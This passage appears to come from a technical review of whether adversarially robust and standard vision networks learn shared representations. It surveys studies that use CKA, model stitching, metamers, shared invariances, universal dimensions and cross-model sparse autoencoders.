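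However, a clear visualisation is weaker evidence than it looks. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that someone can alter a network to produce misleading visualisations without changing its behaviour on photographs. This manipulation requires the network to tell visualisations from photographs. A detector built for a standard InceptionV1 did this with 99.19% accuracy on a robust ResNet-50, so robust models are open to the same manipulation. But visualisations and photographs produced more similar activations in the robust model, which suggests that its visualisations are somewhat more representative.

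Robust features also aren't necessarily the ones people use. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that adversarial training can push a network towards features so robust that it ignores changes that matter to people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust ImageNet models with recordings from macaque visual areas V4 and IT. The robust models had diverged from standard networks but were no more similar to the brain. There is good evidence that robust features are easier to visualize, but it doesn't establish that they are closer to biological vision.

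### Where the difference begins

#### Comparing the layers

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared standard and robust ResNets layer by layer on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. On ordinary images, CKA between a standard and a robust model was very low, even though the models had the same architecture and were otherwise trained the same way.

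They then made adversarial images for one network and gave them to a second one. When both networks were standard or both were robust, their early layers were very similar, and similarity fell towards the output. When the first network was robust and the second was standard, CKA dropped sharply right after the input layer. The comparisons between networks of the same type are a control, because they show that CKA can detect similarity in early layers when it exists.

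Another of their results seems to suggest that adversarial training acts mainly on the deep layers. In standard models, the representations of an ordinary image and its adversarial version were almost the same for up to the first third of the layers, but had almost nothing in common by the last. In robust models, the two stayed similar until about the last ten layers. The early layers of a standard model may still need to change, however, because CKA gives little weight to small differences, and later layers can amplify them. A network can prevent this by filtering out the adversarial alteration in its early layers.

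Adversarial training also makes the layers of one network more alike. Cianfarani and colleagues found high similarity even between distant layers of robust models, and the effect grew with ε. Making the network ten times wider barely changed this. Procrustes and a variant of canonical correlation analysis showed the same trend, so it isn't specific to CKA. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, found the same pattern in networks trained with and without labels. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) reports it on medical images and suggests that the network behaves as if it had fewer layers.

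Deep layers suffer more from overfitting. One of Cianfarani and colleagues' robust networks correctly classified 98.2% of adversarially altered training images but only 44.2% of altered test images. Its early layers settled within about ten epochs, while the later ones kept changing, particularly after overfitting began. Early layers may settle quickly into different states in standard and robust networks, and Cianfarani and colleagues' direct comparison suggests that they do. Their inference that early layers play similar roles in both therefore doesn't follow from the quick settling.

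#### The first block of CLIP

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, also found a difference in the early layers of a ViT. They compared CLIP's image network with two copies that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial images to make them robust. The first block of the robust copies resembled no layer of the original, and the original's first block was most similar to roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust copies. They conclude that the robust models extract low-level features, such as edges and textures, later than the original does.

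To see which layers matter for robustness, researchers replaced parts of the original CLIP with the corresponding parts of a robust copy called FARE, starting from the input. On a set of object photographs, the original's accuracy under attack was 0%. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into tokens raised it to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention layer in the first block raised it to 80.7%. Replacing further layers added little.

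The patch filters had become more sensitive to broad patterns and less sensitive to fine detail, as in Chen and colleagues' smoother CNNs. The first attention layer had almost stopped responding to the image. Its output for a plain white picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random photographs, compared with 0.37 in the original model. The skip connection still carries the patch tokens past this layer, so later blocks can extract the features that the first block no longer extracts.

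Nie and colleagues then imitated both changes in the original CLIP without altering its weights. They blurred the input slightly and replaced most of the first attention layer's output with a fixed pattern, which they tuned on 2,000 images. Averaged over 16 datasets, the modified CLIP was 53.5% accurate under a PGD attack, about the same as FARE at 53.7%, and 67.0% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 56.2% for FARE. If this result holds up, a standard model's deep features can work in a robust model almost unchanged.

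The attacks may have been too weak to establish that. FARE lost only 2.5 percentage points under attack, while Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 lost more than 20, though the attacks had different size limits. The robust copies also started from CLIP's weights, so their deep layers had less opportunity to diverge than those of networks trained separately.

#### Joining standard and robust networks

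Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, used stitching to compare separately trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, joining them after each of their eight blocks. When the stitching layer was trained for ordinary accuracy, standard and robust networks could be joined at any block without losing accuracy. But with this training, even a robust network joined to itself lost much of its robustness, so this version of the test can't show whether robust features match.

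They therefore trained the stitching layer on adversarial images too. The table shows whether the joined network stayed robust.

| Lower layers from | Upper layers from | Joined near the input | Joined in the middle | Joined near the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | Robust model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard model | Robust model | Partly | No | No |
| Robust model | Standard model | No | No | Yes |

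The success of stitching two robust models together fits the high similarity that Klabunde and colleagues and others have measured between such models. It also shows that the stitching layer is flexible enough to preserve robustness when the features are compatible.

The last few layers of a standard model worked well on top of a robust one. Image inversion also worked on the joined network, so the standard layers hadn't discarded the detail that the robust layers preserved. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to exchange because images have already gathered into clusters by class. In support of this, they joined CIFAR-10 networks to a network trained on house numbers and found that the last layers were interchangeable there too. The same effect of shared labels makes independently trained copies similar again near the output, so interchangeable late layers aren't strong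 evidence of shared features.

Balogh and Jelasity locate the largest difference in the middle layers, where a join fails in both directions. However, whether a join works depends on all the layers on both sides of it. If a robust first block feeds seven standard blocks, those seven can amplify any small changes that remain, even if the first blocks of the two models are nearly alike. Failures at early joins alone therefore can't show that the early features differ.

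Their result also seems to conflict with the CLIP study, in which a robust first stage protected a standard network. Shared starting weights probably explain part of the conflict, since Nie and colleagues could exchange layers without a stitching layer. The two studies also used different architectures and attacks.

The evidence suggests that standard and robust models diverge early. CKA drops just after the input in ResNets, the first block changes most clearly in CLIP, and the filters become smoother in two of three CNNs. The difference then seems to grow through the middle layers, where Balogh and Jelasity could no longer join the networks and more units change their labels, before the shared classes make the last layers compatible again. Adversarial training therefore disrupts the early layers, where universality had seemed safest, but doesn't replace them entirely. Chen and colleagues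 could pair some of AlexNet's first-layer filters with smoother robust counterparts at a rank correlation of up to 0.93, which is close enough to count as "analogous" but not as the same feature.

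## Whether robust models agree with one another

Adversarial training makes a network's features less like those of standard networks, but it may also make robust networks more like one another. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. They concluded that robust networks tend towards one set of representations whatever their architecture, a claim known as the modified universality hypothesis. If it is right, something close to strong universality could hold among robust networks even though it fails for standard ones. Studying one robust network closely would then reveal a lot about the others.

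The hypothesis is plausible because adversarial training rules out many of the patterns a network could use, which leaves fewer ways to solve the task. But robustness doesn't always narrow the choice of representation. Braun and colleagues showed that in deep linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights makes the task determine the representations, but robustness to noise in the input does not. This result may not carry over to adversarial training, which uses worst-case changes to the input instead of ordinary noise and is applied to nonlinear networks, so whether robust networks converge is mostly an empirical question.

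### Features that occur together in photographs

Most comparisons of networks use photographs, in which many features occur together. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network with a unit for cat ears and another with a unit for cat tails. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 90 show a cat's ears, 80 show a cat's tail and 75 show both. The two units would have a correlation of about 0.87, even though they detect different things. CKA and similar measures would count this as similarity.

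Image inversion can separate the two features, tails and ears. If the source image shows a toucan and the target image a cat, inversion through a network that recognises cats only by their tails would produce a toucan with a cat's tail. It wouldn't add ears, because they wouldn't bring the representation any closer to the target's. A unit that detects ears in a second network would then not respond to the inverted image, so the measured similarity between the two networks would fall.

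Jones and colleagues compared the penultimate layers of nine architectures trained on ImageNet. On ordinary photographs, the similarity between pairs of standard networks, measured by CKA, averaged 0.67. On images inverted through one network of each pair, they described the similarity as "quite low". Making an architecture more robust raised its similarity to every other architecture, including non-robust ones.

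### Whether networks ignore the same differences

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a very similar test at the same time. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's representation the same. To find out whether two networks m₁ and m₂ share their invariances, the researchers started from random pixels and made a set of images X′ that m₁ represents almost exactly as it represents the photographs X. They then computed

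shared invariance = CKA between m₂(X) and m₂(X′)

The score is close to 1 if m₂ also represents the two sets similarly. Unlike Jones and colleagues' test, this one compares m₂ only with itself, so the two networks can score well without having similar representations.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The robust networks were adversarially trained with ε = 1, which limits the total change to the image. Where there are two figures, each comes from using a different network of the pair as m₁.

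| Images made with | Tested on | Shared invariance | Same predicted class on these images | CKA on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Standard network | 0.56 and 0.61 | 35% and 52% | 0.97 |
| Robust network | Robust network | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% | 0.94 |
| Robust network | Standard network | 0.51 | 56% | 0.54 |
| Standard network | Robust network | 0.41 | 14% | 0.54 |

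The two standard networks look slightly more alike than the two robust ones on photographs, but the robust networks are far more alike on the generated images. A CKA of 0.97 between two copies of a network is therefore weak evidence that they rely on the same features.

In standard networks, shared invariance fell with depth, as other measures of similarity do, but in robust networks it stayed almost as high in the late layers as in the early ones. Adversarial training also raised shared invariance in every layer when one network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. These results are some of the best evidence for the modified hypothesis because they cover the deep layers, where standard networks differ most.

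#### The overlap between robust and standard networks

In the last two rows of the table, standard networks recognise images made with a robust network much better than robust networks recognise images made with a standard one. In the second case, the networks gave the same class to only 14% of images, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. Jones and colleagues also found this asymmetry.

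Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust and non-robust features would explain this. An image made with a robust network contains mostly robust features, many of which a standard network also uses. An image made with a standard network may instead get its representation from faint patterns that robust networks have been trained not to use. Robust networks' features would then be roughly a subset of those that standard networks use, so studying a robust network would correctly identify some of a standard network's features but miss others.

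The asymmetry also appears between robust networks that differ in robustness. Nanda and colleagues trained one network against ten-step attacks and another against weaker, one-step attacks. The score was 0.93 for images made with the more robust network and 0.86 for images made with the less robust one.

#### Limits of the shared invariances

A high score doesn't prove that two networks discard the same information, because m₁ may discard very little. If m₁ preserved its whole input, no other image would have the same representation as the target photograph, and any second network would then score 1. Engstrom and colleagues found that images inverted through robust networks look much more like their targets, so part of the rise in similarity may come from robust networks keeping more of what is visible in the image, rather than from discarding the same information.

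Robust networks still differ in the worst case. Nanda and colleagues searched for images that one network represents like the original photographs but the other represents as differently as possible. On these images, shared invariance between the two robust networks fell below 0.1, about as low as between standard ones, although such images were harder to make for the robust pair.

The training method also matters, which is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ordinary adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. All three methods produced similar accuracy on ordinary and altered images, but shared invariance between networks trained with different methods was only about 0.5 in most comparisons, compared with above 0.9 for two networks trained with the same method. Robustness alone evidently doesn't determine which representation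 a network learns.

### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked whether people and other networks can recognise images generated to match a photograph's activations in one chosen layer of a network. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. They generated each image from white noise and kept it only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of photographs match each other, and the network gave both images the same class.

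People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The researchers tested ten standard vision networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise because they closely resembled the photographs. Recognition declined with depth in all ten networks and came close to chance in the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as they classified the photographs.

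Some of this decline follows from how layered networks work. If two images produce the same activations in one layer, they also do so in every later layer, so the set of metamers can only stay the same or grow with depth. But that doesn't explain why people can't recognise the metamers, since a network could discard more and more information about a dog's lighting or position and its metamers would still look like dogs.

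Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to the other networks, about 28 in all, to test whether only people had trouble recognising them. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and metamers from self-supervised networks were no easier to recognise. Across 219 layers, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. The late layers therefore seem to be insensitive to differences that affect nearly every other system, and these differences vary between networks.

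Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this effect, and neither did training on images with altered textures. The latter raises shape bias, so texture bias doesn't explain why metamers are hard to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of the invariances specific to a network. If it had replaced them with new ones that were just as specific, other networks would not have recognised the metamers better. For every robust network, however, people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs.

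More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that people recognised better. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and human recognition was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one far better. That version blurred its activations before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. Other networks also recognised its mid-layer metamers better. These comparisons mix different architectures and training methods, so they don't contradict the finding that similarity rises with ε when the method stays the same. They do suggest that something about the training besides robustness itself is responsible for the similarity.

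#### Robust transformers

Much of the evidence for the modified hypothesis comes from CNNs, so it is weak evidence about architectures in general. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, included transformers. They made each metamer match a photograph in several networks, optimising it for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, and so on. This should favour features the networks share. They then tested whether about 25 other networks recognised the metamers.

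Metamers from the late layers of a group of robust CNNs looked natural and transferred well to other networks. Metamers from a group of robust transformers also looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers keep textures and the overall look of an image but lose some details that CNNs rely on. The result is only preliminary evidence against the claim that robust networks converge regardless of architecture, because the test used only one group of each type and metamers from a group of standard CNNs also transferred well.

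#### Small changes that affect several networks

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, used small changes to images to test whether networks share features. They added a linear layer to each of a range of networks to predict activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. For each network, they found the small image change that most affected the prediction, then applied it to the other networks.

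The standard networks predicted brain activity about equally well, but image changes that affected one architecture generally did not affect others. Image changes made with robust networks had more general effects and were meaningful. The robust networks were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, so the result doesn't show that robust networks of different architectures agree, but it supports the view that robust networks depend less on patterns peculiar to one network.

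### Whether the agreement extends to other datasets and to predictions

Klabunde and colleagues tested the modified hypothesis most directly. Jones and colleagues had relied heavily on CKA, used only ImageNet and concentrated on representations. Klabunde and colleagues added other measures, other datasets and a comparison of the networks' predictions.

They trained CNNs with ε from 0 to 3 on the full ImageNet-1k and on a 100-class subset, and with ε from 0 to 1 on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. They compared the penultimate layers of every pair of networks trained on the same dataset with the same ε, using CKA, Procrustes, nearest-neighbour overlap and representation topology divergence (RTD). RTD compares the topology of two representations, such as how their points form clusters and loops.

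| Dataset | Architectures | Trend with ε on photographs | Trend with ε on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 7 | Similarity rises | Similarity rises |
| ImageNet-100 | 4 | Significant only for nearest-neighbour overlap | Similarity rises |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | Significant only for nearest-neighbour overlap | Similarity rises |

Similarity between models depended much more on the dataset than on the measure. The four measures broadly agreed within each dataset, so the convergence on ImageNet-1k is not an artefact of CKA. Some measures did give lower similarity than earlier work had reported.

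The missing trends may have different causes. On ImageNet-100, similarity was high overall, which left less room for it to rise. On CIFAR-10, similarity was lower and the networks' accuracy varied widely, from 81% to 94% without adversarial training and from 57% to 86% at ε = 1. These networks may differ simply because some learned the task better than others. Still, if the hypothesis is meant to hold regardless of training conditions, the results shouldn't depend so much on the dataset.

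The results for inverted images are more consistent, but Klabunde and colleagues altered each starting image in three steps, while the code Jones published for the original procedure uses 2,000 by default. Some of their inverted images may therefore match the target less closely. Similarity still rose with ε on all three datasets, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend on a precise match.

#### Predictions that disagree

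On ImageNet-1k photographs, two networks gave the same class to a smaller share of images as ε rose, which suggests that robust networks are not nearly the same. Their full sets of class probabilities also agreed less, with more variation between pairs at higher ε. On inverted images, agreement between predictions rose with ε for both ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10 but remained far from complete.

Falling accuracy explains at least part of the drop on photographs. The seven ImageNet-1k networks averaged about 76% accuracy at ε = 0 and 63% at ε = 3. Two networks often agree because both are right. If their mistakes were unrelated, two networks would both be right on about 57% of images at 76% accuracy, but only about 40% at 63% accuracy.

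Agreement can therefore fall even as the networks become more alike relative to chance. If agreement fell from 75% to 70%, for example, the consistency score κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would rise from about 0.42 to 0.50. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement rose relative to the range that the networks' accuracies allow. They give this little weight because the bottom of that range unrealistically assumes that the sets of images the networks classify correctly overlap as little as possible.

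Unequal accuracy also limits how often two networks can agree. At ε = 3, the best ImageNet-1k network was right on 70% of images and the worst on 53%, so they could agree on at most 83%. At ε = 0, the limit was 92%. Actual agreement was well below these limits, so the networks disagreed more than their differences in accuracy required. The drop in agreement shows that robust networks don't converge on the same answers, but it isn't good evidence that they have less in common than standard ones.

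#### Replacing the classifier

The disagreement could come from the representations or from the last layer, which turns them into class scores. Of the measures used, only nearest-neighbour overlap was lower on images where two networks disagreed, and Klabunde and colleagues found that the difference was typically less than one neighbour out of ten. At least on these measures, the representations therefore didn't differ enough on those images to explain the disagreement.

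They then removed the last layer from the ImageNet-1k networks with ε = 3 and trained a new one on ordinary photographs for 30 epochs, leaving the rest of each network unchanged. The new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original classifiers of either robust or standard networks did, even though they were less accurate and less robust than the ones they replaced, which would normally reduce agreement. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

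Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge. Earlier research found that layers near the input converge first, so the representations may have become similar only late in training. But the new classifiers also had a simpler task, since they learned from unaltered images and fixed representations. Retraining the last layer of standard networks in the same way would show how much of the gain in consistency is specific to robust ones. Under either explanation, robust representations can support much more consistent predictions than the original classifiers produced.

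### Which kinds of sameness robustness increases

The evidence that robust models agree is strongest for the geometry of image similarities. On ImageNet-1k, robust CNNs arrange photographs more similarly to one another than standard CNNs do, and on inverted images the trend holds for all three datasets. Inverted images test more strictly than photographs whether two networks respond to the same features, so features that happen to occur together do not fully explain the agreement. But the increase in similarity is smaller or absent for some datasets, adversarial training methods and architectures.

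Robust networks can probably also decode much the same information from one another's layers. Balogh and Jelasity could stitch two robust networks together at any depth without losing their robustness. However, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) showed in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that ordinary stitching is a lenient test. They generated images that the lower network represents much as it represents photographs, then trained the stitching layer to match the upper network's own responses to those images. If the two networks ignore different aspects of an image, the layer learns the wrong mapping and fails on real photographs. By this test, robust and standard ResNet-18s had less in common than earlier stitching had suggested.

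Raw agreement between predictions falls with robustness, though the networks may agree more than before once one allows for their lower accuracy.

It remains unknown whether individual units match across robust networks. All four of Klabunde and colleagues' measures ignore rotation, so they can't show whether units match. Procrustes also doesn't settle whether the networks share directions up to rotation, because many of these architectures have penultimate layers of different widths. Adversarial training might give robust networks the same axes as well as a similar geometry, but testing this would require the permutation score and the rotation test.

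## What different networks still share in their deep layers

Deep layers look less alike across networks than early layers do on most measures that compare whole layers, even between separately trained copies of one network. But these measures roughly average over a layer's content, so a score can fall even when part of that content is the same in almost every network. Several studies have looked for this shared content by splitting layers into parts and checking how often each part recurs across networks.

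### Splitting a layer into 50 dimensions

The largest comparison is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. Mahner, Roth and colleagues recorded the penultimate-layer activations of 162 networks (99 CNNs, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers and 3 hybrids) for 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

They worked from the similarities between images, so they didn't have to align units or directions. If zᵢ is a network's activation vector for image i, the similarity of two images is

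Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. They then approximated the whole table of similarities as

S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative entries in W

The matrix W has one row per image and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension that records how strongly each image belongs to some group, such as animals or red things. Two images are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. Because no entry is negative, one dimension can't cancel another, which usually makes the groups easier to interpret.

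To measure universality, the researchers paired the 50 dimensions of one network one-to-one with those of another, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine similarity. A dimension's universality score is its average match across all the other networks, corrected for the match expected from shuffled images. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means that every network has that dimension.

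The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network agreed at about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. The ceiling apparently comes from repeating the factorisation, not from training new copies of the network, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a different training seed would cause. An average of 0.54 could mean a moderate match in every network, or a near-perfect match in some and almost none in others.

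The scores don't depend much on the choice of images or networks. When Mahner and colleagues switched to photographs of objects in cluttered scenes, the ranking of networks by average universality correlated at 0.81 with the original ranking. Untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale, so most of the agreement comes from training.

### What the universal dimensions represent

The researchers showed raters the 64 images that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the images shared a kind of object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. The raters answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they saw a shared kind of object or idea, with or without a shared appearance.

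A measure that doesn't rely on raters supports the same conclusion. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between categories of object, such as dogs and chairs, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was within categories, such as between one dog and another.

The dimensions that nobody could interpret still matter. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the network's similarities. The loss had practically no correlation with universality (0.01 across all dimensions), so the dimensions that networks don't share shape each network's geometry about as much as the shared ones.

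Some of these dimensions may still be products of the method. The factorisation can't recover features that overlap in the same directions, and it could split them into groups that are hard to interpret and unlikely to recur. People may also fail to recognise a real pattern that has no name.

Image classifiers have to agree to some extent just before the output, so shared content is especially likely to appear in the penultimate layer. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. At each depth, the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, and their content became more semantic in deeper layers.

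### Whether the design of a network affects its universality

Among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet task, architecture had no statistically significant effect on average universality. It explained an estimated 7% of the differences between networks, but the confidence interval ran from 0% to 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible.

The test also doesn't directly compare the dimensions of CNNs with those of ViTs. If CNNs matched other CNNs somewhat better than they matched ViTs, and ViTs likewise matched other ViTs better, the two groups could still have similar averages. An extreme split would probably have shown up in the averages, because the full set has about twice as many CNNs as transformers, and each CNN would have had far more networks to match. But the equal averages don't show that a CNN and a ViT share dimensions to the same extent as two CNNs do.

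One comparison used ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or naming objects. The type of task explained about 60% of the differences in universality, and networks trained on semantic tasks were the most universal. Average universality for each type of task was between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for all the networks. A network trained only on faces also scored lower (0.056) than networks trained on varied objects (0.102 to 0.106).

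Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This conclusion is fair for the usual range of networks, where neither size nor ImageNet accuracy predicted universality. But the results for narrow tasks suggest that the shared dimensions depend on training with a task or dataset that covers many kinds of object.

Networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting both neural activity in a late visual area of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76), so the shared dimensions may reflect the visual world itself. However, most of the networks learned from labels, captions or photographs that people had chosen, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample favours systems built for tasks people find useful. Networks and people could therefore agree partly because people shaped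 the training.

### A small shared core at every depth

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a similar result by a different method. They divided layers into principal components and tried to predict each component from another network's activations with linear regression. They defined a component's universality as the median, across the other networks, of the correlation between its predicted and actual values on images not used to fit the regression.

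This test covered 20 copies of ResNet-18 with different seeds, 19 architectures trained on ImageNet, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. In all three groups, most components scored near 0 and a small subset scored near 1. Most components were idiosyncratic even when only the seed differed, so differences in architecture aren't needed to explain why so few are shared.

However, counting components exaggerates how much of a layer is idiosyncratic. The smallest components explain almost none of the variance but count as much as the largest. They are also hard to predict from only 872 images, even if the other network contains them.

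In the penultimate layer, the 100 most universal components grouped images into clusters such as people, sports, animals and food, while the 100 least universal showed no clear grouping by meaning. Untrained networks shared components that reflected simpler properties, such as broad changes in brightness. Reducing a trained network to its five or ten most universal components hardly changed how well it matched human brain scans.

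Chen and Bonner also found highly universal components at every depth, with similar distributions of scores from layer to layer. This seems to conflict with the decline in similarity between copies. The results differ partly because Chen and Bonner predicted each component from all the sampled layers of the other network at once, so a deep component counts as shared even if the other network represents it at a different depth. They also discarded the positions of features within the image, which removes another way for two networks to differ.

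### Units shared by different architectures

These two studies compare geometry and decodable information, so they leave open whether any single units match. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for matching units in eight models, including CNNs, ViTs and three models that generate images. The search works as follows:

1. Generate 1,600 images and give them to a second model, such as a classifier.
2. Record each unit's activation map, which shows where in the image the unit responds, and resize the maps to match.
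3. Correlate every unit of the generator with every unit of the other model, over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
5. Keep the generator's units that have a partner in every other model, and group near-duplicates.

About 50 shared concepts typically remained. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, the shared concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, contours and shading.

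Comparing where units respond within each photograph is a better test of shared features than comparing a single value per photograph, because a unit for cat ears and a unit for cat tails respond to many of the same photographs but in different places. The matched units were also useful for editing images. When the researchers adjusted the input of a cat generator until its units matched a classifier's response to a photograph of a dog, the generator produced a cat in the dog's pose.

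But fifty concepts are few compared with the tens of thousands of units in such models. The rule for keeping a pair also sets no minimum correlation. Because the search covers all layers, the result doesn't show how many of the matches are in deep layers.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted such units in much larger models. They matched the MLP neurons of three families of ViTs, with up to 5 billion parameters, to those of image generators, and required each neuron to be the other's single best match. The number of matches followed

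matches = c · N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about five times as many matches, but the share of its neurons that match falls by two thirds. Untrained models had hardly any matches and showed no such trend.

The matched neurons also became more selective with scale. A language model judged whether the images that most activated each neuron showed one coherent visual feature. In larger CLIP models, it found such a feature for more of the matched neurons and fewer of the others.

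Dravid and colleagues explain both trends by competition for neurons. If a feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), the best use of a limited number of neurons is to give the most important features a neuron each and mix the rest in the remaining neurons. The number of features with their own neuron then grows as N^(1/β), slower than N because β is greater than 1. Different networks mix the less important features in different ways, so the neurons that hold these mixtures don't match.

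On this account, a neuron may have no partner even when the other network has the feature. But the explanation assumes that the networks share the same features in the same order of importance, so the good fit is not evidence that they do.

### One dictionary for several networks

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many units, but separately trained dictionaries are unstable and hard to match. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the matching step by training one dictionary of 6,144 concepts on the final layers of three ViTs: DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of concept strengths z. At each training step, the method picks a network i at random, encodes its activations hᵢ, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three:

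z = encoderᵢ(hᵢ)

loss = Σⱼ ‖hⱼ − decoderⱼ(z)‖

The dictionary could partly reconstruct each network's activations from those of the others. Its concepts ranged from colours and curves to dog faces and groups of animal faces. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three networks.

Equal frequency is weak evidence of a shared concept, because a concept could be active on 100 image patches in each network but on different patches in each. Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a concept was active in all three networks on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, this happened at least half the time. But on average, when a concept was active in one network, it was active in all three only 27% to 34% of the time.

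They also report that the concepts most often active in all three networks contribute most to the reconstruction, which seems to contradict the finding that universal dimensions are no more important than others. But at least part of this correlation may come from frequency alone. A concept that is active more often has more chances to be active in all three networks, and it also has a higher average activation, which raises its measured importance.

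A few concepts belonged almost entirely to one network. Some were active only in DINOv2 and responded to the tilt of a scene, the top face of a box, or lines converging on a vanishing point. DINOv2 learns by matching different views of an image and filling in hidden patches, which may explain why it represents geometry that the other two don't.

### Shared and separate parts of circuits

There is much less evidence about circuits than about features. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained shared dictionaries across many layers of pairs of large vision models. For each class, such as rabbits, they pruned each model's circuit to the features it needed, then identified the features that both circuits kept.

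A few hundred shared features per pair were typically enough to retain 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were present in both models, but only one model's circuit kept them. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the models weight the concepts they share. They also transferred a class from one model to the other without training the second any further.

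This is some of the best evidence that deep networks share parts of their computation, but it also shows why shared features aren't enough for strong universality. If two models have the same feature but only one uses it to recognise rabbits, their rabbit circuits differ.

Some of that difference could come from the way researchers extract circuits. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted circuits for the same class from a ViT in different runs. These circuits shared a core of connections but differed in others. A comparison between two models therefore needs a baseline from repeated extractions from a single model.

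### Whether joint training overstates what networks share

Training one dictionary on several networks favours the concepts they share. With three encoders and three decoders, there are nine ways to pair the network being encoded with the network being reconstructed. A concept present in all three networks can reduce the error in all nine pairings, while a concept found only in DINOv2 can reduce it only when DINOv2 is both encoded and reconstructed. This difference matters because the dictionary has a limited size and can use only a few concepts at a time. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this selection pressure.

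They also compared the joint dictionary with dictionaries trained separately on each network. Only 23% of the joint concepts had a close match in SigLIP's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the classifier's. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. Joint training could instead be combining related but different features into one concept. The low overlap doesn't show which explanation is right, because two dictionaries trained separately on the same network also differ.

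Language models provide more direct evidence of the bias. A crosscoder is a similar joint dictionary, often used to find differences between two models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard training objective overestimates shared structure when the two models' activations differ substantially. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to reserve 10% of the dictionary for shared features. These capture the most prominent common patterns and leave more room for features specific to each model.

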